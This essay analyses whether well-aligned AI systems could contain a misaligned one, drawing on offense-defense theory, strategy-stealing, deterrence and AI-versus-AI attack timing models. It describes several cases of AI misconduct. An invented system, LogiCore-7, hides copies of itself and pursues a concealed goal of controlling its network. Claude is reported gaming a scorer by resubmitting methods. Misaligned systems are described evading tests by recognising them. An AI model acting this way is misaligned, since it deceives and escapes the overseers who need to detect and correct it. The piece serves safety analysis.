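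Layers of defense also help. Safety engineers often compare them to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. A front with two independent layers that each stop 90% of attacks holds 99% of the time, as in the example. Adding a third such layer to every front raises that to 99.9%, and raises the chance that all 50 hold from 61% to 95%. But the layers have to fail for different reasons and protect the front that the attacker chooses.

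Barten and Martin estimate which side has the advantage in each of several domains:

| Domain | Present balance | What could decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Strongly favors offense | Whether detection and countermeasures can keep up with new pathogens |
| Cybersecurity | Moderately favors offense | How quickly defenders adopt better tools, and whether mathematical proofs that software is secure become practical for large programs |
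| Persuading whole populations | Unclear, perhaps favors offense | Whether the truth tends to win |
| Persuading individuals | Unclear | Whether AI advisers can reliably counter manipulation |
| Physical attack | Depends on the situation | How fast defenders can respond, and whether anyone invents new weapons |
| Economic footholds | Uncertain | How much wealth a takeover requires |

They call these estimates speculative and don't base them on measurements. Barten also says AI helped write part of the post. The table is most useful for showing where the disagreement is. Only the verdict on biology is confident, so much of the weakest-link case depends on it.

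### The law binds only one side

A misaligned system can copy itself onto hacked servers, spend stolen money, and trick people into working for it. A well-aligned system defending against it has to obey the law because its overseers do, and its owners would be liable if it used the same methods. Barten and Martin think this could be a major disadvantage for the defender.

A defender's options depend on whom it works for. In Barten and Martin's account, a private security company can protect its clients' computers but may have few legal options beyond that. Police have wider powers, but only on their own territory and only after a crime. An army can act abroad at the risk of starting a war, and usually can't act against its own citizens. A security service can act secretly at home or abroad, though discovery could have the same consequences. The remaining possibility is a system that takes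 over functions of the state or closely advises its leader. It could do anything the constitution allows, but everyone would then depend on its alignment, and voters might not accept it.

A system that gained power purely by persuasion might never break a law, so the police would have no grounds to stop it. They also couldn't stop a system that broke the law but stayed outside their territory.

The developer's permission matters too. A developer that discovers its system has gone rogue will probably welcome help. But some developers won't believe that their system is dangerous, and a few may want it to take over because they think it would run the world better. In those cases the defender may have to wait until a crime occurs before it can intervene.

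But a lawful defender also has advantages, including money, staff, credibility and access to the authorities. It can ask a bank to freeze an account or a data center to switch off a machine, while a misaligned system has to steal or deceive to get comparable help. Governments can also loosen the rules for defensive AI, although Barten and Martin point out that this could be dangerous in itself and hard to do before the public understands the threat.

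The legal handicap is probably worst in a fast takeover, when legislators and courts have no time to react. In a slow takeover it matters less once somebody notices, but a careful system would try to avoid giving anyone grounds to intervene until it was too late.

### People are harder to protect than machines

Even a defender with equal resources and no legal limits would have to keep people alive, which a misaligned system may not care about. Engineers can patch a software flaw on millions of computers within days, and an AI system can keep backup copies of itself in many places, but people can't patch or back up their bodies. They also need air, water and food, and they have to meet each other, which spreads disease. An attacker that doesn't share these needs can use any of them against people.

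Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, calls this problem human fragility. He adds that a well-aligned system may also need people because they decide what it should do. If they die before working out what they want, the system loses its source of instructions.

Fragility also makes extortion possible. Christiano imagines a world in which 99% of agents share one set of values and 1% share another. The minority may be able to threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything. The majority can't make the same threat, because it would lose far more by carrying it out. A misaligned system might therefore win large concessions without attacking, if people believed it would carry out its threat.

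If a well-aligned system does whatever its overseer wants, someone could turn it against people's interests by manipulating the overseer rather than attacking the system. Overseers could protect themselves by talking to others only under strict controls, but Christiano expects people to find this much harder to live with than physical isolation, since most would rather live in a bunker with a telephone than in a city without one.

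But machines have weaknesses too. They need electricity, cooling, spare parts and chips from some of the most complicated factories in the world, and people currently run nearly all of this. A system that killed people before it could replace their work would soon break down. It therefore has a reason to wait, and each month it waits gives people another chance to detect it. That reason disappears once robots can maintain the machines, which a takeoff may make possible.

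Christiano suggests that, as a last resort, well-aligned systems could store some people safely and revive them after the danger had passed. He thinks this could work but almost certainly won't be necessary, and that most people would be very unhappy with a world that required it. The suggestion shows that a defender could prevent human extinction, which is the easier task, and still fail terribly to protect everyone's normal life.

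### An attack has weak links too

Many attacks need a long chain of successes, and each step gives defenders another chance to detect the attack. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps and defenders have only a 10% chance of detecting each one. The chance that all 32 pass unnoticed is 0.9³², or about 0.03, so defenders have about a 97% chance of catching the attack at some point.

The result is sensitive to both the chance of detection per step and the number of steps. If the chance of detection is only 1% per step, the attack goes unnoticed 72% of the time. An attack with just three steps goes unnoticed 73% of the time, even if each step has a 10% chance of being detected. The steps may also not be independent, since an attacker that takes control of the monitoring software early could hide everything it does afterwards. Detection helps only if it comes before the damage is done and somebody acts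 on it.

Barten and Martin give an invented example in which the chain breaks. A company deploys LogiCore-7, a logistics system that has passed every alignment test but has a hidden goal of controlling its network. It hides copies of itself and exploits small flaws in the machinery of partner warehouses. Security software run by someone else detects unusual encrypted traffic, and a separate monitor flags that the system is using more computing power than logistics requires. Other AI systems help human decision-makers connect the two warnings, and operators cut LogiCore-7 off before it can go further.

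The example ends well partly because LogiCore-7 spreads gradually and conspicuously. It still shows why some security specialists talk about an "attacker's dilemma". If defenders can still expel an intruder after it gets in, the intruder has to avoid detection throughout, because the defenders need to notice it only once. Bigger attacks tend to be easier to notice. Defenders can also keep their detection methods secret, so an attacker may not know how much risk it is taking.

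Cryptographers have a more exact way to describe an attacker who worries about being caught. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell studied methods that let people who distrust each other carry out a calculation together. Researchers had typically assumed that a dishonest participant either follows the rules or may break them in any way. A covert adversary falls between the two. It may cheat however it likes, but if it does, the honest participants will catch it with at least a fixed probability, which *Covert Adaptive Adversary Model*, by Nargis and Hasan, calls the deterrence factor.

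Let ε be the probability that someone catches the attacker, G what the attacker gains if it succeeds, and L what it loses if caught. Attacking is worthwhile only if (1 − ε)G is greater than εL. In the 32-step attack, ε is about 0.97, so the gain has to be more than 28 times the loss.

This offers some hope for a world with many powerful systems and no single ruler. Peace could last if attackers expect defenders to detect them, stop them before they benefit and punish them for trying. But L may be very small. A system that expects its developer to replace it next month has almost nothing to lose, so it won't be deterred unless detection is certain. Developers could increase L by giving their systems something to lose, but only if the systems believed they would get to keep it.

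Deterrence might also fail against a superintelligent system. It requires that the victims survive the attack, can find and punish whoever was responsible, and can watch the places where someone might prepare for it. A superintelligent system might build its forces underground or in space, attack as soon as it had invented an unexpected weapon, and keep backups that would survive any retaliation. Seth Herd, commenting on Barten and Martin's post, argued that defenses of the kind they describe could work against human-level AI but not against systems that strategize at a truly superhuman level. He considers them a stopgap that could add months to years of safety.

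The objection is strongest if people or much weaker systems do the monitoring. A well-aligned superintelligence could think of the same hiding places and weapons as the attacker, but it would still have to check all of them, while the attacker would need only one.

### When more effort favors the defender

All of this bears on the offense-defense balance, a term from the study of war. Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* defines it as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome a defense that cost $1 million, the ratio is 3 to 1.

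*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that this balance can change as both sides spend more. For example, if a country builds a wall along half its border, attackers can walk around it. If the country doubles its spending and covers the whole border, the wall becomes much more than twice as useful.

The same pattern appears in a simple model of software. A program contains N flaws, and the attacker and the defender each search for them at random. If each side finds x flaws, the attacker finds on average x(N − x)/N that the defender missed. With ten flaws in total, that is 0.9 when each side finds one, 2.5 when each finds five, 0.9 when each finds nine, and zero when each finds all ten. More searching by both sides helps the attacker at first, because they mostly find different flaws, and later helps the defender, because few flaws remain for it to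 miss.

Their model of a land invasion behaves similarly. The front has ten points, and the attacker needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. Neither side can usefully put more than one unit at a single point. If each side has two units, the attacker concentrates its forces and gets 1.2 units through the line. If each has five, nothing gets through, because the defender can place half a unit at every point.

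A parallel takeoff would greatly increase what both sides can do. If the pattern holds, d could fall early in the takeoff and rise later, so the most dangerous period would come before the defenders had enough capacity to cover everything. Surviving that period might matter more than the balance between the two sides at the end of it.

A company can search its own code for flaws before releasing it, which gives defenders a head start. Garfinkel and Dafoe also found that defenders do better if both sides tend to discover the same flaws, which may happen more often when both use automated tools. Similarity between AI systems would help defenders here, even though it makes the systems worse at checking each other's work.

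But Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate how many flaws the attacker can expect to have, whereas in the weakest-link case it matters whether the attacker has any. If a system has 1,000 flaws and each side finds 99% of them, the attacker still has about ten that the defender missed. The defender has to find virtually every flaw before it is unlikely to have missed one. It also has to fix flaws faster than human and AI programmers introduce new ones.

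According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, the balance will shift toward defense in this way if the defender can stop attacks at any point it fully covers and can cover every point with enough spending, but leaves gaps the attacker can exploit when it spends less. The attack must also achieve something if it succeeds at any point, and fail otherwise. They think missile defense probably doesn't meet these conditions, while defense against swarms of drones may.

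Software could meet them, since a program has a finite number of flaws and attackers can't use a flaw once it is repaired. It is much less clear that biology could. Nobody can make a complete list of possible pathogens, and full protection against even one requires reaching nearly everyone. Defenses that work against many diseases at once would improve the odds, but they take time to build.

Shifting the balance toward defense may not help at first. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage, because small arsenals are enough to keep the peace. They do worst when offense has an intermediate advantage, because they need large arsenals to deter each other and any war is a large one. When offense has a big advantage, wars are likely but tend to be short and less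 destructive. That last result is not very reassuring about AI, because people may not recover from losing control to a misaligned system the way a state can recover from a short war.

### Copying what works

So far the attacker has had options that the defender lacks. Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption" is the opposite. He assumes that for any strategy a misaligned system could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people with well-aligned systems could use an equivalent one to gain about as much influence. If a misaligned system gets rich by founding companies, for example, a well-aligned system can do the same and give the profits to its owners. The influence has to be flexible, so that people can decide later how to use it.

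Christiano takes the underlying argument from Jessica Taylor. Suppose misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. Divide the people into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI and equally good strategies. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, so people as a whole should keep 99%.

By the same reasoning, if one system failed, people would lose roughly that system's share of power. If three of four equally powerful systems were well-aligned, people would keep about three quarters of the influence. Losing the other quarter would be serious, but far less so than the total loss in the weakest-link case.

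Christiano considers the assumption a good enough approximation to act on, though not strictly true, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. He thinks the most important is alignment itself. If nobody can build a well-aligned system, people can't copy what misaligned systems do. When at least one developer has succeeded, as in the mixed cases that matter for d, that problem is partly solved and the other exceptions matter more.

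Several of those exceptions are the weaknesses described above, including human fragility, manipulation and threats. Another is recklessness, since a system that doesn't care whether the world survives can use powerful but risky technologies that a careful one would avoid. Christiano doubts this matters much because he thinks causing extinction deliberately is far easier than causing it by accident, but he says he could easily be wrong.

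People also want things other than influence over the distant future. If a misaligned system with 1% of the resources devotes all of them to gaining influence, and people devote only a tenth of theirs, the system ends up with nearly 10% of the influence. AI systems with simple, explicit goals may combine their efforts more easily than people who haven't yet decided what they want. Christiano also lists institutions that pursue their own agendas and changes in values from one generation to the next, though he is less worried about these.

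Wei Dai raised a more basic objection in the comments on Christiano's post. A well-aligned system respects its user's wishes, and users make mistakes, such as failing to understand a subtle or complicated strategy. If the user has to approve each plan, the system can copy only the strategies the user understands, while its misaligned rival has no such limit. Christiano replied that the user could instead ask the system to acquire flexible influence and keep the user in control, without choosing the individual steps. That would make the system more competitive, but the user would be relying much more on its alignment.

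The disagreement over d is largely about which kind of strategy would decide the contest. Well-aligned systems can copy strategies for gaining things such as money, computing power, factories and allies, but copying strategies for destroying things doesn't help. A second pathogen, for example, wouldn't protect anyone from the first. If a misaligned system has to accumulate power before it can threaten everyone, three well-aligned systems can accumulate more and probably outcompete it. If it can do enough damage with what it has at the start, the well-aligned systems' greater resources may not matter.

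Even then, people may not have to match the attacker's strategy. Christiano notes that a majority can stop a minority from doing something harmful. Most societies deal with poisoners by making poison hard to obtain and arresting people who try to use it. For AI, this would require the majority to identify the dangerous system, agree that it is dangerous, and stop it before it acts.

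## What one well-aligned system could do for everyone

A developer that has aligned its own system could help its rivals align theirs, and then there might be no bad system to fight. This could work even if attackers nearly always beat defenders. Most supporters of the best-shot claim instead expect good AI systems to defeat bad ones in some kind of contest.

### Good AI against bad AI

The idea of defeating a rogue AI with a better one came up in a 2019 Facebook argument that a forum user later reproduced as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, wrote that a machine designed only to neutralize a hostile superintelligence would win every time if it had similar computing power, because specialized machines always beat general ones. He compared these defenders to a police force with jurisdiction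 only over AI systems.

Stuart Russell, an AI researcher, called the proposal terrifying. Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher, took him to mean that the defenders would have weapons of their own and might be misaligned too.

LeCun's premise holds for chess, where the rules fix the task and a specialized program can prepare for that task alone. A rogue system can choose where to attack, so its opponent can't specialize in the same way.

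In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio later answered a popular version of the argument, in which everyone has their own AGI and the good ones win because most people are good. He objected that an owner's good intentions don't guarantee a well-behaved AI, and that a majority of good systems might not find countermeasures in time. That is, he doubted that either p or d is high. Armies rarely use bioweapons because a pathogen may infect the side that released it, but that risk wouldn't deter a system that wanted to eliminate humanity.

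In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak argued that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence because the damage an agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. North Korea's current weapons might have let it rule the world 200 years ago, but today it is a poor pariah state. Barak accepts that a hostile superintelligence with no equals would doom everyone. If many actors have superintelligence, he thinks the outcome depends on how they divide their computing power among attack, defense, and ordinary commercial work. He expects the present order to last as long as defense dominates attack, as it does now.

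Barak also thinks very large attacks take disproportionately more resources than small ones, and he doubts that attackers are short of intelligence. He suggests that defenders most needed more of it before Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Attackers who had predicted the consequences better might not have attacked. Better prediction is less likely to deter an AI system that has nothing to lose.

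Even if most systems are well-aligned, it may be hard to keep the balance of computing power in favor of defense. Suppose four developers have equal computing power and three of their systems are well-aligned. If those three spend 10% of their computing power on defense, defense gets 7.5% of the total. A misaligned fourth system that put everything into an attack would have 25%, more than three times as much. To match it, the other three would need to spend a third of their computing power on defense, possibly before they knew of any threat. They could shift more to defense once an attack began, if they had time. Barak recommends always reserving a fixed and "sufficiently high" share for safety, but doesn't say how high.

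His comparison with North Korea also assumes that everyone knows who the adversary is. A misaligned system that had passed its tests would count as one of the defenders until it attacked.

### One good apple

In the comments on *Should there be just one western AGI project*, one of the post's authors replied to a critic who had made the urn argument that, while one bad apple may spoil the bunch, it is also plausible that "one good apple saves the bunch". The discussion covered ways a single responsible company could help without a fight. It could find and share an alignment method that works for much more powerful systems. It could produce convincing experimental evidence that standard training leads to misaligned systems that seek power. Or it could develop commercially viable safety practices, leaving other companies no excuse for ignoring them.

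The critic gave the alignment method a 75% chance of meaningfully changing the risk of catastrophe, the evidence a 30% chance and the safety practices a 20% chance. These are the chances once someone has taken the action. If a developer had a 20% chance of finding such a method and giving it away, the overall chance that it would help would be 15%.

The author thought the good apple would win by a large margin at the capabilities of the time and for the next few years, but conceded that the rule could easily reverse once AI was superhuman, because such systems might design weapons that could end the world.

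That concession is about d, and a good developer can also reduce the risk by raising p. Suppose its own system is certainly well-aligned and it has one rival, whose system has a chance q of being well-aligned. A catastrophe then requires the rival's system to be misaligned and containment to fail:

chance of catastrophe = (1 − q)(1 − d)

If q is 0.5 and d is 0.2, the risk is 40%. Raising either q to 0.75 or d to 0.6 halves it. If d is zero, raising q from 0.5 to 0.75 still halves the risk, from 50% to 25%. So someone who thinks containment is hopeless has even more reason to want the good developer to help its rival.

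There are at least five routes by which one good system could make everyone safer.

| Route | What it mainly raises | What it needs from other people |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening targets | d | Owners of vulnerable systems install the fixes |
| Sharing an alignment method | p | Rivals adopt it |
| Demonstrating misalignment | p | Developers and governments believe the evidence and act on it |
| Testing rivals' systems | p or d | Rivals give access |
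| Stopping dangerous projects | d | Governments agree to it, unless the developer acts alone |

### Hardening targets

If a well-aligned system finds a software flaw before an attacker does, its developer can warn whoever maintains the software. Rival developers don't have to cooperate or even know about the repair, which also protects against human criminals. Some developers already give defenders early access to powerful models for this purpose.

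Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody fixes it. Barak points out that using AI to discover software flaws would be of little use without a way to send digitally signed updates to the affected machines. People can also be slow to abandon software they know is weak. Researchers knew by 1996 that MD5, a method for checking that a file is unaltered, had weaknesses. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used MD5 in 2020.

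If owners fix half of the remaining vulnerable machines each month, one in eight is still vulnerable after three months. Releasing a fix can also help attackers, who may use it to identify the flaw and target machines that haven't installed the fix yet. A system that finds thousands of flaws at once could therefore overwhelm the people who have to fix them, unless it can also write and test the fixes.

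Biological defenses take longer. A system might design a vaccine in a day, but people would still have to test it, manufacture billions of doses and distribute them. It could help more by working in advance on defenses that don't depend on knowing the pathogen, such as better masks, air filters and sensors that detect unfamiliar pathogens. These require factories and public money, so the hardest part might be persuading governments to pay for protection against an attack that hasn't happened.

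### Sharing an alignment method

A working alignment method could make a rival's misaligned project well-aligned before any contest began. AI systems might do much of the research needed to find such a method. LeCun similarly suggested in 2019 that if people can build AI clever enough to foil their attempts to set its goals, they can build equally clever AI to set those goals. Bengio replied that AI systems trained to judge other systems tend to be biased, and that much research remained to be done.

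Some of that research has begun. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in other models, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). The August 2026 study has a bolder title on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

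For each failure, five copies of Claude worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and sent the model to a separate program for scoring. Each copy then posted its result for the others to build on. The copies couldn't use their own answers, or those of any stronger model, as training data.

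A method's score was the share it closed of the "safety gap", the distance between the original model's score and a perfect one. If a model started at 0.4 and reached 0.85, the method closed 75% of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks for each failure so that a method scored zero if even one benchmark showed no improvement. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

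According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They also improved scores on a benchmark Claude had never seen and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The small models included Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Microsoft's Phi, so Claude was already correcting models made by Anthropic's rivals, though only small ones whose weights anyone can download.

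The study also compared Claude with 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each to devise a method for one of seven failures. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the humans couldn't test and improve their ideas, while Claude's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

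The size of the difference also depends on which humans we compare Claude with. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap, while six researchers' methods closed 20% on average. But Anthropic reports that Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human method, which suggests that the best human method closed roughly two thirds of the gap.

Another experiment is more relevant to a takeoff, in which developers would want today's system to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5, which scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, tried to fix all ten failures together in an early version of Opus 4.8, which scores 158. After about 60 hours it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Its best solution used only about 2,400 training examples. However, Sonnet was trying to improve results on the same automated audit that produced these figures,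 and the early version of Opus had already received some alignment training.

An earlier study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reported that AI agents outperformed human researchers at investigating how to train a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. If these results hold for much larger gaps in capability, a careful developer that had fallen slightly behind could still help a rival ahead of it.

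These results all concern failures that people already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, and they acknowledge that benchmarks are only a proxy for behavior in real use. Claude also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. A monitor caught these attempts, but Claude was not trying very hard to hide them. A misaligned system that behaved well to pass its tests would be a much harder problem, because there might be no bad score to improve.

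Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if the AIs doing the research aren't sabotaging anything. They are most concerned about tasks where human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a test on a weak model implies about a powerful one. If developers train these AIs to win the approval of human reviewers, the mistakes that remain will be the ones reviewers tend to miss. Some will be mistakes that people would rarely make, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model that it is being tested for scheming.

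Later experiments usually expose such errors in physics, but in alignment the first clear sign of an error could be a catastrophe. If every developer had adopted the same flawed method by then, all their systems might fail together. Sharing a method therefore raises the correlation between systems as well as p, so the case for sharing it depends on how strong the evidence is that the method works.

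Companies may also refuse to share a solution. The critic in the good-apple discussion thought a real solution would contain valuable trade secrets, and had seen companies share little of the safety research that was directly useful in products. The author replied that sharing would fit many companies' stated missions, but accepted that they might not share.

Since then, Anthropic has also published the software behind its automated researchers so that others could align their own models with it. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, published an AI agent that reduces sycophancy and other failures with little human help. This is some evidence against the critic, but developers would probably be less willing to share a method that also made a system much more capable.

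Rivals would also have to use the method. A comment on *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* points out that solving alignment leads to a world of aligned AGIs only if the solution is easy enough, or coordination good enough, that every new AGI adopts it. A developer that is behind in a race has a reason to skip any method that slows it down. Barak writes that there may be no convenient gap between the first expert AI safety researcher and the widespread use of powerful AI agents, so some rivals' systems could already be in use when the method is ready.

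### Demonstrating misalignment

A developer could show that its rivals haven't solved alignment even if it hasn't solved the problem itself. It could train a system in the standard way, document the system seeking power against the developer's wishes, and publish the experiment for others to repeat. Rivals that had dismissed the danger might then test more carefully or change their training, which would raise p.

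According to the good-apple argument, such evidence would probably change attitudes among researchers, executives, regulators and open-source developers. With it, researchers could also vary the training to learn what causes the problem. On this view, the evidence would be less likely to appear if only one of the top five companies, picked at random, were still operating. Having several developers would be useful partly because one of them might look for a problem that the others would rather not find.

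The critic doubted that evidence would be enough. If a government responded by stopping other companies until safety improved, that would be a form of centralization, which the critic wanted anyway. If companies were persuaded to hold back, they might gain one to three years before open-source developers and others reached the same capabilities. The critic also expected the evidence to be murky and people to disagree about what it meant.

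Rivals would have reason to doubt a leading company's warnings, because the company benefits if they slow everyone else down. Skeptics can also say that the researchers provoked the bad behavior with an artificial experiment. Publishing enough detail for a rival to repeat the experiment on its own system would do more to address doubts about the company's motives than doubts about the experiment.

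Evidence might also create a commercial reason to be safe. The author expected customers to prefer an aligned AI because they would benefit from it personally. But participants later noted that many customers, including one of the participants, had switched to more capable models that blatantly lied. A system with hidden goals would be even less likely to lose customers, since it would probably behave well in everyday use. One commenter replied that customers might still worry about rare betrayals if they had seen similar systems carry out well-planned ones in the laboratory.

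### Testing rivals' systems

A well-aligned system could look for misalignment in other developers' systems. It could invent situations that tempt a model to misbehave and read far more records of the model's behavior than people could. If it found a problem and the developer fixed it, p would rise. If the developer refused, everyone else would at least know which system to guard against, which would raise d.

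This requires access to some of a rival's most closely guarded secrets. Developers may accept an independent tester more readily than a competitor, and they have good reason to want one. Anthropic admitted that its own pre-release audits gave no warning of the serious misalignment behind several Claude models' attacks on real computer systems, and it agreed to give METR broad access to investigate.

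Passing a test is weaker evidence that a system is well-aligned if misaligned systems can recognize the test. Suppose 20% of systems are misaligned, and a test flags 80% of those but also 5% of the well-aligned ones. A system that passes then has only a 5% chance of being misaligned. If misaligned systems usually recognize the test and it flags only 20% of them, a system that passes still has a 17% chance of being misaligned, which is only slightly lower than the 20% before testing. Half of the flagged systems would be well-aligned, so a flag would be a poor basis for shutting a system down.

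A developer might instead try to prove that its own system is well-aligned, and so win customers from rivals that can't do the same. The critic guessed that fewer than 500 people could check such a proof, and perhaps nobody could. The author replied that people often accept safety claims that only a few experts can check, and could defer to a regulator or a government AI institute. That may work as long as the experts understand the argument. Bowkis and colleagues warn that alignment methods for superintelligence may rely on arguments that no human can follow. The experts would then need AI systems to check the proof, and would have to know whether those systems were trustworthy. Having rival AI systems test each other might help, but they could collude.

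### Stopping dangerous projects

Some developers may ignore every warning and refuse every offer of help. If one such developer appears each year, each has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and nothing can contain their systems, the chance of avoiding one for ten years is 35%. Lasting safety would then require someone to stop these developers.

A well-aligned system could help governments track advanced chips, detect secret training runs and check whether countries were keeping to a treaty. The critic in the good-apple discussion thought the defenses most likely to work looked like central control over AI development, whether by treaty, by restricting who can use powerful computers or by destroying the computers.

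The most extreme version is a "pivotal act", a term popularized by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. It means a single action, usually taken with the help of a powerful AI, that greatly improves humanity's long-term prospects, for example by preventing anyone else from building a misaligned superintelligence. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky's example is a system that destroys all the world's graphics processors, the chips that companies use to train AI. He used the example to indicate how powerful the system would have to be, and was not proposing it as a plan.

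A system able to destroy every advanced chip could also do enormous harm if its developer were wrong about its alignment. The developer would be staking everything on one system, much as under the winner-take-all rule. If the system acted only against systems that had failed a test like the one above, it might attack as many well-aligned systems as misaligned ones.

Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, objected that planning a pivotal act does harm long before anyone can carry it out. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he argued that a company intending to shut down everyone else's AI by force gives other companies and governments good reason to treat it as a threat, and they may race to avoid being at its mercy. The plan could also damage trust within the company, whose staff would have to be comfortable with using force against outsiders. Critch thought many institutions could bring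 about the same outcome together, so it was a mistake to assume that a single developer had to do it.

If Critch is right, planning to stop rivals by force also makes the other routes harder. A rival is unlikely to let a company test its systems, or to adopt that company's alignment method, if the company may be preparing to disable it. Such a plan could therefore lower p, years before it could raise d.

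Even a developer with no such plan might face the same problem. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* warns that deploying an AGI could provoke violent attempts to stop it. A nuclear-armed government whose data centers suddenly failed might respond before finding out whether the system responsible was well-aligned. Enforcement by broad agreement would avoid much of this danger, but governments might not finish negotiating the agreement before the takeoff was over.

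### The deployment problem

A cautious developer also has to decide when its system is safe enough to use, a choice Holden Karnofsky examined in *Nearcast-based "deployment problem" analysis* (2022). He imagines a company called Magma that expects to build transformative AI soon, and an international agency called IAIA that wants all developers to be careful. Magma faces what Karnofsky calls action risk if it deploys too early, because its system may turn out to be misaligned, and inaction risk if it waits too long, because someone less careful may cause a catastrophe first.

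Suppose Magma's system has a 10% chance of being misaligned, and three more months of work would reduce this to 5%. Assume that a misaligned system would cause a catastrophe, while a well-aligned one would remove the threat from rivals as soon as Magma deployed it. Waiting is safer only if the chance that a rival causes a catastrophe during those three months is below about 5.3%. If that chance is 8%, waiting raises the total risk from 10% to 12.6%.

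Magma also has options between doing nothing and giving its system free rein. In related work, Karnofsky suggests that careful developers share information that makes AI safer and hold back what mainly makes it more powerful. During those three months, Magma could publish an alignment method or a worrying experiment once its staff had checked it. If that persuaded the least careful rival to slow down, Magma could wait longer.

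## How a lead of weeks or months changes the contest

Magma can safely wait only until a rival catches up. How much a lead helps depends on how quickly a powerful system could attack or defend, and on how fast AI is improving at the time.

Opinions differ widely on whether a lead of weeks or months would be decisive. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, says that those racing to be first hope the first self-improving system will pull away fast enough to cripple rivals that are only slightly behind. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that even a small lead becomes insurmountable once AI does all the AI research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more skeptical, arguing that a very advanced system might overpower everyone who has only today's AI but have no such advantage over a rival whose system is slightly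 weaker.

### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a simple model of this contest in their draft *The Polarity Problem*. The draft has probably not been peer reviewed, since the Center for AI Safety's page on Cameron Kirk-Giannini names a journal for another paper by the two philosophers but none for this one.

The model has two AGIs, both of which plan strategically and seek power, and four lengths of time:

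- **Takeoff time** runs from the moment an AGI exists until it is acting on its own and can plan an attack or a defense. This is a more specific meaning of "takeoff" than a period of rapid self-improvement.
- **Lag time** is the delay between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the follower's.
- **Attack time** is how long a system needs, after its takeoff, to plan and carry out an attack.
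- **Defense time** is how long it needs, after its takeoff, to plan and carry out a defense.

An attack is any action that permanently disempowers a rival that has not completed a defense.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make eight assumptions. There are only two systems. Only the leader can attack, and only the follower can defend. Each acts as soon as it can. Both know which of them is ahead, but neither knows what the other has decided to do. They meet only once, and they can't bargain. An attack always succeeds if the follower hasn't finished its defense and always fails if it has.

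If we start the clock when the leader's takeoff begins, the leader can complete its attack after its takeoff time plus its attack time. The follower starts later, so its defense is ready after the lag plus its own takeoff time plus its defense time. The leader wins if

takeoff time + attack time < lag time + takeoff time + defense time

Both systems have the same takeoff time, so it cancels out:

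**attack time < lag time + defense time**

Suppose that after takeoff the leader needs 10 days to prepare an attack, the follower needs 8 days to prepare a defense, and the follower is 1 day behind. If takeoff lasts 100 days, the defense is ready on day 109 and the attack on day 110. If takeoff lasts 10 days, they are ready on days 19 and 20. In both cases the defense is ready one day before the attack, so the follower survives.

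The leader is certain to win if its attack takes less time than either the lag or the defense alone. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use this to calculate a minimum chance of victory. They imagine someone who expects the lag to last months and the attack and defense to take days, with the defense taking about half as long as the attack. This person assigns a 90% probability to the lag being the longest of the three and 2% to the defense being the longest. The leader wins in both cases, so its chance of victory is at least 92%. In the remaining 8%, the attack takes longest, and the leader wins only if the lag and defense together take longer than the attack.

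They also calculate the chance of victory when each of the three times follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). These are their two examples, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Lag | Attack time | Defense time | Chance that the leader wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (3) | 6 (1) | 3 (1) | about 1 |
| 15 (3) | 30 (3) | 3 (1) | about 0.003 |

In the second example, the lag and defense add up to 18 on average, 12 less than the attack. The standard deviation of that difference is √(9 + 9 + 1), or about 4.4, so the leader needs a result 2.75 standard deviations better than average. All these inputs are illustrative, since nobody knows how long an attack by one AGI on another would take.

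### Systems that can choose

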